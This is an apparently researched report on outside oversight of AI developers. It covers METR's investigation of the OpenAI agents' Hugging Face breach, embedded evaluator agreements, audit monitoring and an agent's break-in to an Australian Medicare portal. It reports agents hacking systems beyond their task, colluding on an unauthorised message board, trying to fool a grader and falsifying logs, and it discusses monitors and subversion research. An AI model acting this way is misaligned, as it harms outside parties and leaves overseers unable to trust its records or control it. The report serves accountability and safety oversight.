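The investigators also could not question the main model involved, which was unreleased. They could use GPT-5.6 Sol, but *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that Sol accounted for only about 5 percent of the activity. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the main model and that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a reasonable precaution, since the model had just broken into another company, but it meant that the investigators could not change one instruction, run the model again and see whether it behaved differently, so they had to infer its reasons from the records.

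### How complete the evidence was

OpenAI chose those records, at least at first. METR could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems directly. On the first visit, the investigators received about 80 transcripts, each a record of one AI agent's actions and reasoning, and about 150,000 entries from a message board that the agents had used without permission. They asked for more and received about 200 more transcripts. The full set of 1.2 million entries arrived late on the last day. In their first draft, the investigators warned that they could not draw confident conclusions.

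On August 3 the evaluators proposed a much broader set of data. They told OpenAI that they could also continue with the data they had, if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose the second option, saying that collecting everything would take substantially longer.

On the second visit, the investigators estimated how much was missing from their transcripts. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators found the agents behind only three of those. They should have found almost all fifteen if the transcripts had been nearly complete. Fifteen is a small sample, and OpenAI later found the agents behind three more in the same transcripts. But when OpenAI repeated the exercise with about 300 messages, it could trace only a quarter of them,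 and it estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 percent of the relevant activity.

The investigators had reported the problem in their August 7 draft, and five days later OpenAI invited them back to see a fuller collection of 1,196 transcripts. OpenAI had selected these with a simple text search similar to one METR had outlined. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and identified a likely author for six more. They concluded that the agents in the collection were responsible for well over 95 percent of the activity on the board.

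OpenAI's willingness to cooperate is encouraging, but the episode also shows how much a short investigation can miss. If the work had ended after the planned two days, the investigators would have had less than half of the evidence. Cotra told The Indian Express that they learned about some of the most important features of the incident only on their last day. OpenAI may have helped fill large gaps in the evidence because they would otherwise have been disclosed in a public report, though it may simply have wanted a better report.

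The additional evidence was more than three people could read in a few days. There were over a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (tokens are the fragments of words that models process). The three gave most of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages. METR reports that these copies overlooked data, invented differences between two sets of transcripts and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. One copy described an agent's deceptive request to a Hugging Face project without making clear that the request was malicious.

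The investigators used Sol to examine the evidence, although Sol had taken part in the incident. They noticed no deliberate lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have caught any. A model from another developer might have been a useful check if OpenAI had let one read the transcripts. METR thought that nobody could have done a similar investigation by hand in the time available. That is probably right, but OpenAI had set the time limit as one of its terms.

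### Who controlled the report

OpenAI had agreed from the start that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could remove any other non-public information from their report. It commented on four drafts between August 2 and August 24 and redacted parts of the last three. It limited quotations from the models' raw reasoning to thirty, down from more than a hundred in the private version, so the investigators paraphrased others. It also removed some figures and details of method to protect its intellectual property.

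METR states at the top of the report that OpenAI made no redactions important to the conclusions other than those noted in the text. This is much better than silent deletion, because METR would have had to qualify or withhold the statement if OpenAI had cut anything else that mattered. Readers must still trust METR's judgment of what mattered, and METR acknowledged pressures on that judgment. It depends on good relations with developers, and it was conscious that a harsh report might discourage them from inviting anyone in after the next incident. These considerations affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. It also edited the report's emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI, which it had not done for the Sol evaluation two months earlier. METR stands by its conclusions, and nothing suggests that it changed a finding to please OpenAI, but outsiders cannot measure how much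 the wording softened.

Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research nonprofit, rejects the idea that trade secrets require such terms. She told The Indian Express that outsiders get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, even though the makers of those systems also care about intellectual property. OpenAI replied that it had invited the researchers in and supported the publication of their report, and that it would use what it learned to better support future investigations.

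Despite these limits, the investigation gave the public information that otherwise could have come only from OpenAI. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated were in contact with one another, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had first said that the models were looking for solutions to the test, but METR found that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. A developer who believed OpenAI's first explanation might protect the solutions and leave the scorer exposed.

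On the third visit, the investigators found that agents had falsified small parts of the record in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of the total. The falsifications they found were experiments and easy to spot, but later investigators now know they can't trust such logs without checking them.

OpenAI published its own report on the same day. According to The Indian Express, it covered the two months of the incident in less depth than METR covered the one week it examined. OpenAI had seen METR's drafts, but METR did not see OpenAI's report in advance and had no mandate to check it. So nobody outside OpenAI had publicly tested the company's account of the other seven weeks or so.

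METR and Redwood tried out a deeper kind of access at OpenAI that same summer. From July 21 to August 11, each sent a researcher to examine the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. The researchers could see internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They were escorted and worked on OpenAI devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and this time the evaluators could not disclose the redactions on their own.

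| Exercise | What the evaluators could examine | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2023 | Early versions of the model, without fine-tuning | METR had no right to disclose its findings |
| Anthropic's sabotage report, 2025 | Unredacted drafts and further non-public evidence | Anthropic redacted its own report; METR published an opinion on the cuts |
| Four companies, February–March 2026 | Internal models, their reasoning and non-public information | Companies approved the release of non-public evidence but could not edit |
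| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Final model, "railfree" version, raw reasoning and questionnaire answers | OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve |
| Hugging Face breach, July–August 2026 | About 1,300 transcripts, message-board data and nine researchers, but not the main model | OpenAI could redact anything non-public except the general scope and terms |
| OpenAI's monitoring system, July–August 2026 | Internal code, documentation and some technical staff | Broad summary only; evaluators could not disclose redactions on their own |

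Over these years, developers gave evaluators more access but not more freedom to publish. The evaluators who saw the inside of OpenAI's monitoring system could tell the public less than those who reviewed Anthropic's report from outside. A developer takes a bigger risk when it shows more, so it has a reason to demand tighter control over what evaluators publish. An evaluator that can only ask for access has little to bargain with except its refusal to take part.

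### Government testers

Government institutes also relied on agreements with developers, but their governments gave them very different bargaining power. In August 2024 the US Commerce Department announced that OpenAI and Anthropic would give CAISI's predecessor access to major new models before and after release. Britain's AI Security Institute had only the political promise developers made at Bletchley Park.

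By the summer of 2026 the American government had shown that it could compel AI developers as well as make requests of them. On June 12 it barred people who were not US citizens from using two of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it could not tell which users were citizens. The government lifted the restrictions at the end of the month. The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* describes a letter in which the commerce secretary reportedly wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in its models, collaborate with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. OpenAI staggered the release of GPT-5.6 after the government asked for time to test it. The newsletter also cites a report that CAISI and the National Security Agency would help set and monitor the standards for such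 approvals.

CAISI's access still depended on developers' consent, but a company that refused now had reason to fear for its product. The British institute could make no comparable threat, and it temporarily lost access in 2026 because of a decision in Washington, not because any developer refused. A private evaluator such as METR had even less leverage. Its one advantage was that it was open about its terms. Anyone can read what OpenAI let it see in August, whereas the White House's testing framework was not public.

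## Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. He wanted companies to let outside evaluators work on their premises and committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, made the same pledge that day. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), he promised evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems.

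That would be a big change from the Hugging Face investigation, in which METR had to ask OpenAI for records and wait for them. An employee can look around, notice something odd and ask a colleague about it, but usually can't publish the answer. To be useful to the public, embedded evaluators need the same access as employees and the freedom to publish what they find.

### The dispute over publication

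On October 13 Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared the findings would reveal trade secrets. A second Reuters story two days later, carried by CNA, cited an unnamed person as saying Anthropic had since become more open in the talks. Another source described the main difficulty, which is that a company's most valuable secrets can also be evidence of how risky its models are.

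A developer might discover a training method that doubles the speed at which its models improve. The public has good reason to want to know that progress has sped up, but an evaluator who describes the method would reveal it to competitors, who would want to use it. Without describing it, the evaluator can still report the faster progress, but can't show readers why they should believe it.

METR published its proposed terms on October 14. It asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to be open about redactions and limits on access, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Employees may be less frank in interviews if their employer knows who said what, and a warning about a model is less useful once the model is on sale.

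METR also described how it would study models that a company has not released. To understand the worst plausible outcomes of a developer's AI agents, its researchers would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee working on similar questions. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that this included training code and the company's simulation tools. METR was negotiating with both companies, so the proposal was partly a negotiating position, but outsiders could still compare the eventual agreements with it.

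### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced on October 15 that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic would therefore show this information to evaluators, who would publish evidence and reasoned conclusions about the risks. The company hoped this would narrow the gap between the evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own.

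Anthropic is sorting evaluators into three tiers. Those in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, which is in this tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and has already published a pilot review of the previous report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can redact their reports, but the evaluators can challenge the redactions in public. The top tier combines similar publication rights with access like an employee's.

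So far METR is the only evaluator in the top tier. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after the current review, so an evaluator may be able to move to a higher tier. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, which is Accenture's AI business, and has had early discussions with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

The six METR researchers have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, a digest of a TechCrunch story, adds that Anthropic encourages employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, the risks from models that do not do what their developers intend. This could matter more than the hardware, because employees who talk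 freely can tell evaluators about things they would not have thought to search for.

METR still has no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture (the design of the network). The first two exclusions are easy to defend, although without customer data METR can't check for itself how people misuse Anthropic's models. Excluding architecture is harder to defend. If a new design let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, evaluators would learn less from its chain of thought, and METR couldn't inspect the design to find out whether this had happened.

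Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. The comparison fits METR's working conditions better than its authority, because METR is at Anthropic by invitation, while a bank can't tell its inspectors to leave.

Anthropic says it can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. According to UA.News, those categories include the three kinds of information that are off limits. METR can publicly disagree with a redaction as long as it does not reveal the redacted information.

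This is an improvement on OpenAI's monitoring pilot of the previous summer, when the evaluators could not disclose redactions on their own. Readers still can't judge a disputed redaction for themselves, because they can't see the passage. But if Anthropic redacts too much, METR can tell readers, and a journalist or legislator can ask the company why.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its evaluators on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a lab that studies how models work internally. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's promise of access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", such as checkpoints, source code, training data and discussions with the engineers responsible. Each evaluator's access depends on the question it is studying, and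 the four agreements differ a good deal.

A team of six from Apollo Research will work within OpenAI for four months to investigate subversion. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) defines this as a model's attempts to undermine its own or its successors' alignment or the mechanisms that control it. Earlier joint work gave the team a reason to look at training in particular, because it showed that as reinforcement learning went on, models could come to favour what the grader seemed to want over what users had asked for.

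The newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that Apollo will assess:

1. Training did not give the models an incentive to subvert.
2. Strong tests do not bring out subversion.
3. The models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

The claims support one another. For example, if the evidence for the third is that no alarms were raised, it is only as strong as the fourth, because undetectable attempts would not raise alarms either. For the first stage, OpenAI will provide selected models and checkpoints, including unreleased ones, with relevant training data, evaluation results, and records of the behaviour its monitors flagged. Apollo plans one report on training incentives and another on the remaining questions.

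Transluce has a shorter and narrower assignment. For six weeks from early December, its staff will examine the tests that OpenAI uses after training to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task properly. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists access to a handful of models, including at least one that is internal-only, and to their raw chains of thought. The team can also read selected evaluations, many transcripts of earlier runs and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe, and it may bring some of its own tests.

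METR intends to carry out two assessments at OpenAI. One will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date (the trial-and-reward stage of training), including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR will set its own priorities within that run and can change its searches and experiments as it learns more. The other, on which they have only a preliminary agreement, will test OpenAI's monitors again. Mother Jones found a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that the scope would be "less expansive" than METR's October proposal.

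Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly so that OpenAI's researchers can fix problems, and will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks, with some justification, that this looks a lot like contract work. Help with debugging may make the models safer, but work done mainly for the company's own researchers is not oversight on behalf of the public.

The table compares the three agreements with the most detailed published terms, as the companies and evaluators announced them.

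| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and company practices | Whether models subvert alignment or control | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Selected models, checkpoints, data, records and researchers | A handful of models; selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
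| Limits on access | No customer data, privileged information or model architecture | OpenAI may refuse because of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property | OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| Redaction | Narrowly defined categories | Confidential information, including evidence | Intellectual property and other non-public information; no results on internal-only models |
| What the evaluator may say about the limits | May publicly dispute redactions | May explain how redactions affect its conclusions | May report refused requests and restrictions that affected its conclusions |

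### Interviews and attestation

Apollo's team can hold substantive conversations with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches the team, it has to involve OpenAI first. OpenAI told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to more people. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She also objected that none of the four could read the company's internal Slack messages, which might show what employees tell one another.

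Apollo also can't freely publish information from those conversations. Suppose an engineer tells the team that a monitoring system stopped working for a week in October. Apollo can look for logs that independently confirm this, or ask OpenAI for an attestation, a formal statement from the company. If the logs don't confirm it and OpenAI declines, Apollo has to leave out what the engineer said. It may tell readers that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions.

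The rule has a reasonable justification, since employees may misremember events or know only part of the story, and an evaluator that published unchecked claims would soon lose the trust of its readers and the company. But the rule also lets OpenAI influence testimony about its own conduct. An engineer may keep quiet if she expects the company to see her claim and work out who made it. METR's proposal for private interviews would reduce that pressure, though someone would still have to check what employees said.

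A company can also attest to something false in good faith, as NSA officials may have done before the surveillance court. If Apollo has good access to records, it can learn from an interview where to look in them, and OpenAI's refusal to confirm the interviewee's account matters much less.

### Whether the companies can withhold bad news

Press coverage of the agreements gives conflicting impressions. Boero (2026) wrote in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic would not be able to silence its evaluators. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, complained that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the evaluators investigate.

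Apollo states that OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". OpenAI can still ask Apollo to remove an embarrassing passage if it is also confidential, and a great deal of information inside an AI company is confidential. Apollo could then publish its conclusion and explain how the redactions weakened the case for it.

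Suppose Apollo finds that a new training technique taught a model to hide its intentions. Apollo could presumably report that training had encouraged concealment, but OpenAI could ask it to leave out the technique, the data and perhaps the experiment that revealed the problem. Readers would have a serious accusation with little supporting evidence, and OpenAI could dispute it without addressing the details.

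Transluce has editorial control of its report but can't publish any results, good or bad, about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a large gap, since the model mainly involved in the Hugging Face breach was unreleased. Transluce will, however, give its complete findings, including those about internal models, to the Safety and Security Committee, a board committee of the OpenAI Foundation.

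The same committee helps settle disputes. Transluce first takes a disagreement about access or redactions to its contact at OpenAI, and can then escalate it to executives and the committee. If that isn't enough, it can also approach the committee directly. The committee is independent of OpenAI's management but still part of the wider organisation, so it can't give Transluce an outside decision as a court or regulator could.

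Anthropic has given up its veto over METR's findings and may redact only within set categories. On paper this is the strongest protection in any of these agreements, but it covers only METR. SecureBio, in Anthropic's lowest tier, needs permission to publish at all, so its publication rights are weaker than those of Apollo or Transluce at OpenAI.

### METR's assessment of progress at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, examined whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before and how much of the change came from using AI to do the work. If AI speeds up its own development, dangerous abilities could appear sooner than anyone has prepared for.

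The assessment was a separate project from METR's embedded programme, although the embedded team had arrived a few weeks earlier. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that work on the assessment began well before the embedded programme. The assessment also had different terms, which let Anthropic redact any non-public information from the report. It therefore shows what deep access can achieve but doesn't test the narrower redaction rules announced in October.

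METR's researchers worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They interviewed staff and studied data on training, computing power and the test results of unreleased models. They also saw the company's analyses of the acceleration of AI development and its forecasts for future models, according to METR's summary, which uncutnews.ch reposted in German as *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*.

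Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic makes nearly as much progress in one year as it used to make in two. METR also made a broader estimate, that the current pace on well-specified tasks is about double the pace from March 2024 to October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

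METR attributed roughly 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. For example, if the pace rose from 1 to 2, it would have reached only about 1.2 without AI. Staff told METR that they mostly used models as assistants and that fully autonomous contributions were still minor, though there were signs that this would change soon.

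The company's employees gave much higher figures. In informal Slack polls, those using the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, around double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people had answered quickly and because speeding up one person's work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. A programmer who finishes her code in an hour instead of a day may still have to wait a week for the experiment that uses it.

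METR listed reasons why its estimate could be wrong. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on messier work. Growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive. On the other hand, progress could speed up further as Anthropic automates more of its research. METR saw no evidence of major obstacles in the next 12 months, but it was not confident in that conclusion and had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the assessment. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that members of the team also disagreed with one another.

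Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors) that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. This makes the finding somewhat more credible, because the researchers were less likely to have gone looking for it.

METR also compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with the private version and other internal data. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Nobody outside the company could have discovered this from published material. The finding is the assessment's clearest example of the benefit of deep access, and Anthropic let METR publish it.

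### What a reader can still check

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers advance. METR could state its overall conclusions about risk and whether they depended on redacted material, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. However, some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered, and METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgment much more than was ideal.

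McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He gave two reasons for them: what drives the acceleration is commercially sensitive, and publishing it could help others go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. The second reason is serious, since a public warning about rapid progress should not also show others how to achieve it. But both reasons apply to much of the same information, so a reader can't tell whether Anthropic would have published a given passage if safety had been its only concern.

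Readers can examine the scores of the models that Anthropic has released. Mowshowitz points out that these scores alone are also consistent with progress having jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. METR's higher estimate depends on unreleased models, three of which, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October. If Anthropic eventually sells those models, outsiders can test them to see whether they get similar scores, though this useful check would come late.

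For comparison, Anthropic's September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated an acceleration of at least 1.5 times. The later card for Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7 times, and METR explained that its own figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. The estimates are consistent, but all rest on data from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

McCandlish's statement that many of METR's conclusions match his own doesn't settle the matter either. Although a company might be expected to play down a finding that alarms the public, Anthropic was about to sell shares on the stock market, and investors may like to hear that its models are improving twice as fast. McCandlish promised that within weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis, which readers could compare with METR's.

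Outsiders have almost no way to check two important conclusions. The first is that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. The public can't check this without seeing how Anthropic divides its computing power and how its researchers spend their time. The second is that no major obstacle lies ahead. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of possible obstacles, so readers know only that METR looked and was not sure of its answer. Readers also can't verify that the August risk report understated the acceleration, since they have only the public version.

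The report might have been fuller under the October rules. If customer data, legal advice and model architecture are the only grounds for redaction, Anthropic probably could not have removed most of the evidence about what was speeding up its research. But UA.News does not say its list is complete, and a company could interpret "architecture" broadly. The embedded team's first report will be better evidence of what Anthropic means by "narrow".

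### Whether OpenAI kept Altman's pledge

Tomek Korbak worked at OpenAI and was the technical contact for the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face breach. Pravda.ru's *Independent researchers claim OpenAI communication protocols hinder deep safety audits*, a rewrite of NPR's story, reports that he thinks the new programme contradicts Altman's pledge because it treats auditors like contractors hired for specific tasks. Mowshowitz agrees that the programme does not meet the commitment, and says former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions unacceptable. He notes that OpenAI presented the programme as support for its promises under the White House Accord and did not mention what Altman had said on September 12.

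Transluce, which signed one of the agreements, states that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. This damages OpenAI's case more than anything these critics say, because Transluce has no obvious reason to belittle its own agreement. Apollo describes its access as scoped. METR has considerable freedom within one training run, but an employee would not normally be limited to that run. These terms don't provide the employee-like access that Altman promised.

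It is less clear whether OpenAI has broken the pledge or has not yet kept it. The company told NPR that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads the work at OpenAI, said the evaluators were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they mattered most for checking its safety claims. A narrow question can also be a good way to start, since Transluce will learn more in six weeks from one set of tests than from a general tour of the company.

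OpenAI also has a security reason to go slowly, since each outsider with broad access is another person who could lose a laptop or fall for a scam. A pilot lets both sides find such problems while the damage is still limited. Anthropic was also cautious, giving employee-like access to only one organisation, which it had already worked with on several reviews.

That example also counts against OpenAI. METR had worked with OpenAI for years too, and had investigated OpenAI's worst known incident that summer. In October, Anthropic showed that a developer could give METR's staff broad access to internal systems. A month later, OpenAI offered METR a smaller role. The lack of an industry standard can't fully explain the difference, because Anthropic had no standard to follow either.

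The evaluators had reason to accept OpenAI's offer, since none of them could force it to offer more and refusing would have left them with no access and nothing to report. They run some risk of lending credibility to an exercise too narrow to find much. Apollo and Transluce tried to reduce that risk by insisting on the right to explain publicly the limits on their work. Apollo calls this right "meta-transparency" and considers it essential to the pilot.

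Transluce's agreement with OpenAI should soon make it possible to judge OpenAI's intentions. Transluce's report will list what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Both sides also plan to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, though they have not settled the details. If OpenAI then grants the requests it turned down in December, the claim that it was only starting small will be much more believable.

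## Checking compliance between audits

Monitoring compliance means continuing to check it after a one-time test. A restaurant inspector who finds a clean kitchen in March has tested it. To monitor it, she would also need to visit unannounced in June, read the refrigerator's temperature log and hear from the cooks. Overseers of AI developers need similar ways to learn what happens between audits.

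### How a correct audit goes out of date

Suppose an auditor spends three weeks testing a model's hacking skills and correctly reports that the model can't break into a well-defended network. During the tests, the model had no internet connection, and the company's staff used the model only to answer questions. The events in the table are invented, but each is something a developer might ordinarily do.

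| Date | What the company does | What happens to the finding |
|---|---|---|
| March 2 | Receives the auditor's report | It is correct |
| March 4 | Trains the model further on programming tasks but keeps its name | The auditor tested a different version from the one in use |
| March 6 | Connects the model to a web browser and a tool that runs code | Tests without these tools no longer show what the model can do |
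| March 9 | Lets 300 copies do research overnight without a person approving each step | No outsider has examined this use |
| September 2 | Admits the auditor for the next scheduled audit | The auditor learns of the changes after six months |

If a company replaces its model a week after an audit, the report still accurately describes the old model, but a reader who relies on it may be wrong about the new one. The company has not lied or broken a promise. The new model may be as harmless as the old one, but nobody outside the company knows whether it is.

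Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings expire when their assumptions fail. Each certificate would list the conditions it rests on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how the company deploys the model, and define which changes are large enough to require a new review. After such a change, the certificate would automatically lose some or all of its force until an auditor had done that review. In the example, the certificate could lapse on March 4 instead of lasting until September. Aviation has a similar rule, under which an organisation must seek an amendment to its approval if changes mean it no longer meets the requirements.

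With expiry dates of this kind, readers would no longer have to assume that an old finding still holds. But it is hard to decide which changes should cancel a certificate. If every small update did, companies would seldom have a valid one and readers would learn to ignore the warnings. Counting only large updates could let many small ones add up unnoticed. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed threshold. They also want companies to tell auditors about upcoming changes, so without some independent check the system would depend on the company it is meant to monitor.

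*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) judges that findings from tests of a model's behaviour go out of date fastest, because people keep finding new ways around safeguards. Findings about access controls and logs last longer, and findings about who can approve or stop a launch last longest. These are judgments rather than measurements, and the paper concerns auditors who report to a company's own board, but an outsider's findings would go out of date for the same reasons. The paper also cites a 2024 estimate that major models came out about every 110 days, which would mean about three releases between annual audits.

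### Inspections, triggered reviews and automated feeds

Brundage and colleagues propose checking things that change quickly more often than things that change slowly. Auditors would look closely at a company's management and safety culture once or twice a year. A training run, a release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review, and software would continuously monitor things that can change within hours, such as a product's settings.

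A company can prepare for a scheduled inspection, but even surprise visits miss a lot. Suppose a company breaks a rule for 30 days in a year, and an inspector who visited on any of those days would notice. If the inspector makes n surprise visits on random days, the chance of catching the breach is

1 − (1 − 30/365)ⁿ

One visit has about an 8 percent chance of catching such a brief breach, and twelve visits have about a 64 percent chance. Even monthly surprise visits would miss more than a third of these breaches and would take a lot of staff time. Inspections are a form of police patrol, and they work better for lasting conditions, such as poor security, than for brief violations.

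Triggered reviews direct effort to the moments when risk is most likely to change. But they happen only if the list of triggers includes the event and someone notices it. In the example, an overseer whose triggers covered only public products would not have reviewed the company's decision on March 9 to let 300 copies work overnight, because it was neither a release nor an incident.

An automated feed could continuously send the overseer data such as the model version in use, the computing power each project uses and any alarms. Because the feed is continuous, the company can't schedule its conduct around it. However, the feed contains only what its designers thought to record, and the company usually runs the machines that produce it.

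According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI reported in late October 2026 that its new monitors flagged the Hugging Face breach more than 30 hours ahead in a replay. OpenAI already knew what that attack looked like, so an incident its engineers had not studied would be a harder test. The monitors would help an outside overseer only if their alerts reached someone outside OpenAI.

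Models can also corrupt the records. METR had already found falsified entries in the Hugging Face logs. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* says that on October 1 the security firm Asymmetric Security reported that OpenAI's agents had covered their tracks after gaining unauthorised access to government websites. A monitor that works well by reading one model's chain of thought could also miss more on the next if the newer model writes down less of its reasoning. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* reports that OpenAI changed its models' design so that they can think for longer before writing each fragment of reasoning, which may make them more capable but harder to follow.

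### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

An overseer can also ask the company to report its own incidents. This takes few resources, and the company has details that nobody else has. But the company may miss an incident, report it late or get the facts wrong.

In June 2026 OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. One task was to find government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). OpenAI expected the model to use published statistics. After failing to get non-public data from another Australian agency, an agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

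The Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach on November 23. The table follows the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which uses Australian dates. It was June 18 in the United States when the breach took place.

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| August 12 | OpenAI has recorded the breach internally by this date | 54 |
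| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| September 11 | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| September 15 | The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| September 19 | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |
| October 6 | An OpenAI executive apologises at a parliamentary inquiry | 109 |

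OpenAI found the breach only because the Hugging Face incident had led it to review billions of earlier training and testing runs. It also found unauthorised or questionable activity on the websites of three other Australian bodies, though it said its models had not accessed individual medical records. OpenAI then emailed its notice, with an offer of a briefing and supporting evidence, to an address where members of the public report security flaws. The agency checked that inbox only once a day.

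It took 92 days for the prime minister's office to learn of the breach. Up to 54 of those days passed before OpenAI recorded it, another 29 before OpenAI told the Australian government, and the last nine within the government. A strict reporting deadline could have removed most of the 29 days but none of the 54, because a company can't report what it has not noticed. Shortening that first delay would have required better monitoring of the model while it was running.

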